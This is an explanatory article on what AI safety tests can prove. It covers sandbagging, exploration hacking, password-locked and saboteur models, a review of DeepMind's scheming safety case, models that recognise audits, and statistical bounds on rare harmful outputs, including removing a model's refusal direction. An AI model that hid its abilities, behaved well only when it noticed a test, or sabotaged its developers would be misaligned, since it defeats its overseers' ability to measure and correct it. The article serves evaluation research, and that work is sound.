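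The claim that training covers whatever happens in the test is easiest to defend when the developer draws the training and test tasks at random from one large pool, but dangerous tasks are scarce. Suppose a developer has ten and puts five in each set. If "colluding with another AI" is in the test set and is the only task the model sandbags on, training does not address the sandbagging. Developers may also make the two sets different on purpose, because training a model directly on the test task can teach it a skill it did not have.

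The same problem can arise more subtly because a model can often tell which text it wrote itself. It could faithfully imitate human demonstrations during training, then recognise its own writing during the test and go back to underperforming. Redwood Research repeats a suggestion by the researcher Fabien Roger to splice human text into the model's answers at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict who will write the next word.

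Whether training punishes underperformance depends on the people supplying the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct answers, so those answers have to be at least as good as the model's own best work. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts and has to be able to tell its best work from merely decent work. Both become difficult once models are better than people at the task. People can partly compensate by spending a week on something a model did in five minutes. But models also solve problems in ways that people wouldn't choose, so training a model to work like a person could make it worse. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.

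The last premise, that punished behaviour disappears, has some intuitive support because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, and developers already know that a handful of examples can stop a model from refusing requests. But good demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few. If the model sandbags on one task in a thousand, removing that habit barely improves its average training score, so training may not remove it, even if that one task is the dangerous one. Some abilities may also arise without direct training. A model that learns how to learn on the job over a few days might generalise to a month, even if its developers cannot train it on month-long tasks.

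Reinforcement learning can also fail because it reinforces only what the model tries. If a model avoids its best strategies, training can't reinforce them. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Redwood Research thinks people can often deal with crude cases by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does so. It also mentions *gradient hacking*, in which a model arranges its own reasoning so that training can't change its aims, but it worries more about the ordinary failures above.

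### Tests on models built to underperform

Whether training removes hidden underperformance is partly an empirical question, and researchers have a way of studying it. They train a model to hide an ability, and then see whether someone without the key can get it back. The built sandbagger serves as a positive control, a model known to have the property in question. If it scores *l* while hiding the ability, *p* when the builders unlock it, and *e* after elicitation, then

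$$\text{recovery} = \frac{e - l}{p - l}$$

If recovery is 100% or more, then *e* ≥ *p*, so the elicited score would have been a valid upper bound on this particular model's hidden capability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. On tasks with long answers, such as programs or mathematical solutions, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. On one task, explaining what was wrong with a faulty program, fine-tuning on good demonstrations never brought the model up to its performance with the password.

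Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well, and the locked model often remained far below its unlocked score no matter how many it was trained on. The paper points out that this weakens an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3, in which the company had elicited dangerous capabilities by training on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning usually worked if the locked model sometimes got the answer right. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it seldom produced a correct solution to reward. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the experiments are now mainly of interest for their method.

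The UK AI Security Institute turned the method into an auditing game, described by Taylor and colleagues, in which a red team prepared two sandbagging models and three honest ones, and a blue team had to tell them apart. One sandbagger, Cedar, was based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on most tests unless it saw a password. The other, Oak, sandbagged only on capture-the-flag challenges, and the indentation of its tool descriptions served as its password. The red team also gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

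In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use detectors that read a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit to deploy. One of the models it accused, Yew, was a copy of the small, trusted model it had been given for comparison, with added layers that did nothing. Cedar's pattern of scores looked natural because it came from a real, weaker model, which counts against using such patterns as evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

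In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test, it took one correct answer from a stronger model, fine-tuned on that single answer many times over, and kept the version that scored best. This always raised Cedar above its unlocked score, a recovery of more than 100%. The team caught Cedar but still got only two of the five models right, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on capture-the-flag challenges. When the researchers trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so recovery was roughly 270%.

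A recovery of 270% means that the demonstration did more than undo the sandbagging. Honest models sometimes improved too, by ten points in two cases, which made it hard for the blue team to tell them from sandbaggers. This matters much less for an upper bound, because a developer that trains every model this way and treats the result as the ceiling does not need to know which models were sandbagging. However, the ceiling may be too high to be informative. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

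Testers can try to get a tighter upper bound by training a model on one task and testing it on another. This worked fairly well with Cedar, where a single demonstration from a science test raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. It failed with Oak, where a demonstration from a reasoning test raised its score on that test by seven points but did not improve its hacking score. Redwood Research's worry about training that fails to cover the test was therefore justified in at least one case. Testers have to choose between training on tasks close to the test, which can teach the skill and inflate the upper bound, and training on less similar tasks, which can miss a model that sandbags selectively.

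*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to bring out the abilities of some strongly locked models, but supervised fine-tuning on correct examples recovered them. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) studies what happens without perfect demonstrations, when supervisors are weaker than the model and cannot fully check its work. On mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reliably drew out the abilities of models built to sandbag. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* adds that the model must be unable to tell training from deployment. The tasks were also short, and a long programming or research project gives a model many more chances to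 make a mistake unnoticed.

Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers has the best record, at least where such answers exist. This is somewhat reassuring for tests of known skills, but nobody can write correct answers for a kind of attack that hasn't been thought of yet.

All these results come from sandbaggers that people built, and a natural one could differ in ways that matter. A password lock is a simple rule added by narrow training. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a natural model might hide an ability for other reasons, and in ways that depend on context in a much more complex way. In a toy experiment, they found that models locked from the beginning of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Taylor and colleagues warn that a natural sandbagger might also adapt to the elicitation. However, it might be easier to catch than Cedar, which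 underperformed by reflex, because it might have to reason about when to hold back, possibly in text that its developers can read.

Researchers can build tougher sandbaggers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used one whose internal activity changed along with its answers when the password was missing, on the assumption that this would make it harder to unlock. But researchers still chose how that model hides its ability. Redwood Research thinks that success against several very different built sandbaggers would be fairly strong evidence, because it would suggest that the mechanism doesn't matter much. Even then, researchers could not run the test on an ability that nobody knows how to unlock, because the builders have to know *p*. And a natural model able to interfere with its own training might hide that ability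 from the tests designed to find it.

These tests are therefore also one-sided. If an elicitation method fails to restore the performance of a model deliberately built to underperform, its results are not a reliable upper bound on capability. If it succeeds, it has removed only one kind of underperformance, and the developer still needs an argument that any underperformance in the real model is similar.

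### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

In a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind used test results as an upper bound. It claimed that the model cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Supporting this claim does not require proving that the model's aims are good, which is harder.

DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both *situational awareness* (roughly, an understanding of what it is and its circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. It also argues that the tested model lacks at least one of the two, based on the model's poor performance on proxy tasks. If *A* and *S* are the model's true levels of awareness and stealth, and *A*\* and *S*\* are the levels that severe harm requires, then DeepMind had two upper bounds, *A* < *A*\* and *S* < *S*\*,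 and needed only one of them to hold.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the case by six outside reviewers, who spent about four person-months on it. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses, but disputed most of it. They graded the evidence for a claim by how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The stealth results gave "moderate confirmation" that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacks such stealth in deployment, where it would matter. The reviewers reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

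The reviewers explain why in one of their *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments against the safety case. DeepMind did not show that the model wasn't sandbagging. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. It was also unclear exactly what DeepMind had tested, since a deployed system might have tools and accumulated context that the tested one lacked. The reviewers go further, arguing that behavioural tests alone are not enough for such a high-stakes decision when nobody can see inside the system.

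Sandbagging is a particular problem for this safety case because it could undermine both bounds at once. A model could deliberately fail both sets of tests to appear harmless, so having a second bound doesn't protect the argument against sandbagging. DeepMind can't simply answer that its model lacks the situational awareness to sandbag, because the evidence for that is a low score on the awareness tests, and a model with that awareness could have scored low deliberately.

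Barrett and colleagues also dispute the premise that severe harm requires expert stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled. Barrett and colleagues respond by citing two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it.

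The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. The reviewers supplied their own definition because DeepMind's paper does not give one. Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show how often a deliberate saboteur without much stealth would succeed. They do show that a system with the right access can do enormous damage without any stealth. For such a system, an upper bound on stealth is not an upper bound on harm. A second counter-case is that an AI has advantages over an employee, because it can work faster, repeat the same error in many places and produce more than its overseers can read.

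None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. The reviewers set out to argue that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards its own case. They also applied the standard appropriate to a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had meant it only as research. They conclude that poor test scores did not show, to that standard, that the model was unable to scheme. They add that any finding of inability would hold only for a limited time, because situational awareness makes a model more useful and developers are working to increase it. They ask that a safety case of this kind state which observed behaviour would make it invalid.

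## What a test with no observed failures proves

The tests described so far measure how well a model can perform. Many safety tests instead count how often a model does something harmful, such as helping with a request it should refuse, and the count is often zero. A count of zero gives an upper bound on the failure rate but does not prove that the rate is zero. The bound comes from a short formula, which makes its assumptions easy to see.

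### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that one result does not change the chance of the next. The model passes one trial with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a clean run is unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

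$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, or who have not yet had a serious complication with it themselves.

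The approximation is good when *n* is above about 30. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the exact formula for much smaller drug trials. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but not to show that the combination is harmless.

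*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. At that rate, the model could still fail about 5,700 times in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials with no failures.

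The limit also can't show which of two models fails less often if neither fails during testing. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes testing a model before and after further training on secure code. Two thousand runs of each version typically produce no failures, so both get the same upper limit of 0.15%, and the testers don't know whether the training made failures rarer.

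The 95% upper bound is also not a best guess of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire when the numbers go into later decisions. Suppose a company knows that its current model fails 0.3% of the time, and a new model has just completed 520 trials without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.57%. If the company treats that bound as the new model's failure rate, it will keep the old model, although the new one may well be safer. Winkler and colleagues prefer that people state what they believed before the test and work with the whole range of rates that remain plausible.

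### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

The weight of the evidence is a separate matter from the upper limit, because it depends on which possibilities the testers are trying to tell apart. Suppose they want to know whether a model fails once in 1,000 uses or once in 2,000. They can divide the probability of a clean run at the worse rate by its probability at the better rate. This is the *likelihood ratio*:

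$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_{\text{worse}}}{1-p_{\text{better}}}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n(p_{\text{worse}}-p_{\text{better}})}$$

Multiplying the earlier odds of the worse rate by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ near zero is strong evidence for the better rate, while a Λ of 1 is no evidence either way. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without failing, and one that fails once in 2,000 has a 77% chance. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a Λ of 0.77, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the worse one a 44% chance.

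| Worse rate and better rate | Clean run at worse rate | Clean run at better rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of worse rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

The upper limit is 0.57% in every row, since it depends only on *n*. The likelihood ratio approaches 1 as the harm gets rarer, because even the worse model would probably pass. Kaur's choice to set the better rate at half the worse one makes only a small difference. Even if the alternative were a model that never fails, the ratio for a one-in-1,000 model would be 0.59, and the probability that the tested model is the worse one would fall only from 50% to 37%.

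Safety benchmarks can give strong evidence about common harms. Kaur wrote the paper partly to answer critics who conclude that the benchmarks are close to worthless. A model that fails 1% of the time has about one chance in 186 of passing 520 prompts, and passing all 520 cuts the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of nearly 14. Even with 299 prompts, a 1% model has less than a 5% chance of passing. Seven of the eight public test suites in Kaur's audit are at least that large, and the eighth, XSTest, instead measures how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 uses, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest suite.

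Kaur's audit assumes the harm rates, because developers have published few measurements of them. It also shows that comparing two models' failure rates takes much more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model. None of the eight suites has that many.

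The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds. The regulator should then require a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean prompts when the worse rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is one in 10,000. Kaur assumes that testers can realistically run at most 100,000 independent trials. For harms rarer than about one in 72,000, even that many clean trials would not halve the odds, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence.

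Kaur points out that, when a 1% harm rate is compared with a 0.5% rate, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This claim is weaker than it sounds because a single failure in 520 would also favour the better model, since a 1% model would fail about five times on average and a 0.5% model between two and three times. Kaur acknowledges this later in the paper. The worse rate must be between about one in 750 and one in 375 for a single failure to count against the model and still be weaker evidence than a clean run. The case for testing common harms doesn't need this comparison, because the clean run is strong evidence anyway. One reproducible failure also proves that the model can do the harmful thing, but how often it does so is a separate question.

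### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

People who write tests often start from a few templates, or reword the same request many times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the extra versions add little information. Survey statisticians allow for this with a correction called the *design effect*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

*m* is the average number of prompts in a family, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, which is 0 if related prompts give unrelated results and 1 if they always give the same result. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 2%, and the clean run reduces the odds of a 1% rate by a factor of about two instead of nearly 14. These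 figures are rough because the exact formula applies to whole numbers of independent trials. Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

Measured correlations are often higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation between questions that share a rule is about 0.9. Its thousands of questions give as much information as about 130 independent ones, and accounting for this raises its margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton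 and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts in several security tests by meaning and found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The same formula applies when testers repeat one prompt. However many times they repeat it, the answers provide no more evidence than 1/*ρ* independent trials. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times each, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Repetition is still useful for finding prompts on which a model fails only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of answers even at the setting that makes a model's output most predictable. If each answer to a prompt had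 that chance of failing, three answers would include no failures 84% of the time.

Developers don't always publish enough for outsiders to make the correction. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 counted 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company collected five answers to each prompt. Kaur notes that readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result published with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none published with the correlation.

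A run with no failures contains no variation from which to estimate *ρ*, so testers have to borrow a value from an earlier test that had some failures, or assume a pessimistic one. An earlier test can't always supply that value. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that if every problem in a category comes from a single source, no analysis of those problems can show how much results differ between sources.

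### When the test differs from real use

Independent prompts give a bound only for the kinds of request in the test. Kaur proves this with a short counterexample. Suppose, for example, that a model fails on every request in Welsh and on no others. It will pass a test of a million English prompts, but if 99% of real requests are in Welsh, it will fail 99% of the time in use. Without an assumption linking the test to real use, a test with no observed failures therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

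One sufficient assumption is that no kind of request is more than *c* times as common in real use as in the test. The real failure rate is then at most *c* times the rate on the test. With *c* = 10, a test of 520 prompts with no failures gives an upper limit of 5.7%. But if users make even one kind of request that is missing from the test, no value of *c* is large enough, and developers can't list in advance everything users will ask.

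Kaur measured this mismatch for ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where 1 means identical, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and less than 0.06 to the real queries. The benchmarks may still serve their purpose, because their designers were imitating attackers, and real attacks may resemble the benchmarks closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing tests.

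*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which people tend to read as real-world probabilities. It suggests multiplying the failure rate in each category by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. After the adjustment, its estimated failure rates are about one per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven per 100,000 for hate. This corrects the mix of categories but still assumes that real requests within a category are like the test prompts, so the result is an estimate rather than an upper limit.

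### Graders that miss harm

A test also records a failure only if someone or something recognises it. When a trial reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In AI testing, another language model usually checks for failures.

If the true failure rate is *p* and a grader catches a share *s* of harmful outputs, testers see failures at a rate of *s* × *p*. A run with no observed failures puts an upper limit on that product, and dividing the limit by *s* gives the upper limit on *p*. If the grader catches one harmful output in five, an upper limit of 0.57% on the observed rate becomes 2.9% for *p*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the fuller formula, which includes false alarms. Ignoring them leaves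 the upper limit valid, because they only add to the observed failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to adjust the pass mark instead. If a grader catches one in five and raises no false alarms, testers have to show that the flagged rate is below 0.2% to show that the failure rate is below 1%. That takes about 1,500 prompts with no flagged outputs, rather than the 299 needed with a grader that makes no errors.

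If *s* is zero, there is no bound. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, so the rule of three would have put the share of faulty conversations below 3%, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The grading model had often detected problems, and its notes recorded a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. These notes never affected the pass/fail decision because the developers had based it only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

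In another batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. A valid upper limit on harm requires a *lower* limit on the grader's hit rate, so a tester whose safety grader performed like this check should divide by 0.06 rather than 0.22. The 0.57% then becomes about 9%.

Even a well-measured hit rate for a grader may not carry over from one model to another. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of a model's answers could raise a grader's miss rate on harmful outputs by up to 24 percentage points. Some graders passed every harmful output when the answers were written to deceive them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders against more than 6,000 human labels and found many false alarms, which shows that reported attack success rates are often too high. However, its human labellers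 saw only outputs that an automatic grader had already flagged, so it can't show how many harmful outputs that first grader missed, and an upper bound depends on that number.

### Red-team campaigns and positive controls

Skilled attackers adapt their attempts to the model's responses instead of working through a fixed list of prompts. Kaur argues that an entire campaign of this kind is one trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. A second trial requires a different attacker who knows nothing about the first campaign. If five campaigns of 100 attempts each all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 45%. Counting the attempts as 500 independent trials would give a limit of 0.6%.

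A failed attack campaign can still be much stronger evidence of safety than a failed prompt. If campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 uses, it would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, none of them producing the harm, to lower the odds as much. But if campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failed campaigns divide the odds by less than eight. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and they show that testers need to know how often an attack works on acceptably safe models as well as on unsafe ones.

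Testers need a positive control, a case known to have the problem, to learn how often a method finds that problem. *SteerCheck* (2026), which concerns audits of a technique for changing models' internal activity, treats a negative result as uninterpretable until the same test has worked on a positive control. Kaur writes that AI developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

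In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. A human auditor, working with an automated auditing agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost those findings when it summarised thousands of them.

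Three out of three is a good result from a small sample. A method that catches a share *q* of saboteurs catches three in a row with probability *q*³, which is 5% when *q* is 37%. The 95% lower limit on the detection rate is therefore 37%, so a method that misses most saboteurs could still have passed. Testing on more controls could raise that limit. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that their makers trained them not to admit. A method that caught all 56 would have a lower limit of about 95%, though only for hidden behaviours like those in the set.

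The test set should also include benign models, because an auditor who flags every model will have no misses. To win Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, described earlier, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each benign model.

A control can be useless if the model being audited recognises the test. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, and they warn that a real one might behave well whenever it noticed an audit. Suppose an audit catches 90% of the control saboteurs and never accuses a benign model. If it caught real saboteurs at the same rate, a clean audit would divide the odds of sabotage by ten. But if there is a 95% chance that a real saboteur can recognise audits of this kind and behaves well in all of them, it passes one audit with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 95.5%, so a clean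 result hardly changes the odds. Even after a thousand audits, its chance of passing them all would still be at least 95%, because the same ability protects it every time. Kaur argues more generally that if a model settles on one way of behaving once it infers that it is under test, more results from that test add almost no information.

Some developers discard runs in which the model seems to have noticed that it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which testers ran each scenario 20 times and dropped any run that a grading model rated as test-aware. Even if no runs were dropped, 20 runs without a failure would give an upper limit of 14% on the failure rate for that scenario. The filter also removes only runs in which the grader can detect awareness, so runs in which the model recognises the test without showing it stay in the data and count as good behaviour.

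## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Under the rule of three, plain sampling requires too many queries to be practical for failures as rare as one in a million. To use fewer queries, researchers can measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries, or they can make the model fail more often and correct for the increase. Both methods give estimates, which can be too low.

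Both methods rely on the fact that a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the tokens' probabilities, so the same request can get many refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trick wording. For each request, they compared 10,000 random samples with one "greedy" output, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

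| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts requests, so Llama's 74% doesn't mean that 74% of its answers were harmful. The percentages also depend heavily on the grading model. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never complied would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's result is some reassurance, because if the false-alarm rate is the same for all five models, false alarms could account for at most 18% of requests.

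### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, starts from the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance *p* that one random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that has never produced a harmful answer has a value of *p*, and *p* is much higher for some queries than for others. In most of the experiments, *p* is the probability that the model writes one particular sentence containing a key fact about a dangerous substance. The researchers can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers.

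They then convert each probability into a score that spreads out the very small values:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line by least squares. With *S*(*ψ*) as the share of queries that score above *ψ*, the line is

$$\ln S(\psi) = b - a\psi \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = \frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Here *ψ*ₙ is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Converting it back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

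Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. From the first point to the second, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Extending the straight line lowers it by another third for each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast probability for the worst query is 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000. The forecast depends heavily on the few queries with the highest probabilities. If the one-in-1,000 query had a probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18%.

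The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose tail is straight on this scale. They justify this partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and partly by checking the fit. When they measured *p* by drawing real answers, many, but not all, of the tails were roughly straight.

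The researchers tested the forecasts on 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast of the worst query | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
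| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line is clearly better and errs more often on the cautious side. But a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, and this forecast was too low about a third of the time. Although it was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases, its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three powers of ten on average.

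Jones and colleagues also tried to predict which of two models would find the more dangerous query for a given budget. In this test, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew the further ahead they predicted. Overestimating is safer for a developer than underestimating, but individual forecasts can still be too low.

Small risks add up across many queries, so the worst query is not the only concern. If a million queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain. Jones and colleagues also forecast this *aggregate risk*, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten. They found that it could be high even when no single query was particularly dangerous.

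They give no uncertainty range for their forecasts, which they tested over at most three orders of magnitude. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which excludes attackers who adapt. Even ordinary changes in wording can greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each StrongREJECT request 25 times, without trying to make the requests more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

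Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecast was close. This was a fairly easy test, because the random split meant that almost every request in the larger group also appeared in the smaller one with different wording, and because the larger group, which stood in for deployment, was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one.

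### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Jones and colleagues mostly used fixed sentences because drawing enough real answers to find rare harmful ones takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with *importance sampling*, an old statistical technique for rare events. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each answer to correct for how much more likely the unsafe version was to produce it.

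To build the unsafe version, the researchers record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and take the difference between the averages. Partly removing this "refusal direction" while the model runs makes it refuse less. Estimates become erratic if the unsafe version differs too much from the original, so the researchers blend the two versions' token probabilities and can switch to the original model after the first few tokens of an answer. They choose the strength of each adjustment using a tenth of the requests.

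If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the same for the unsafe version, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* samples is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

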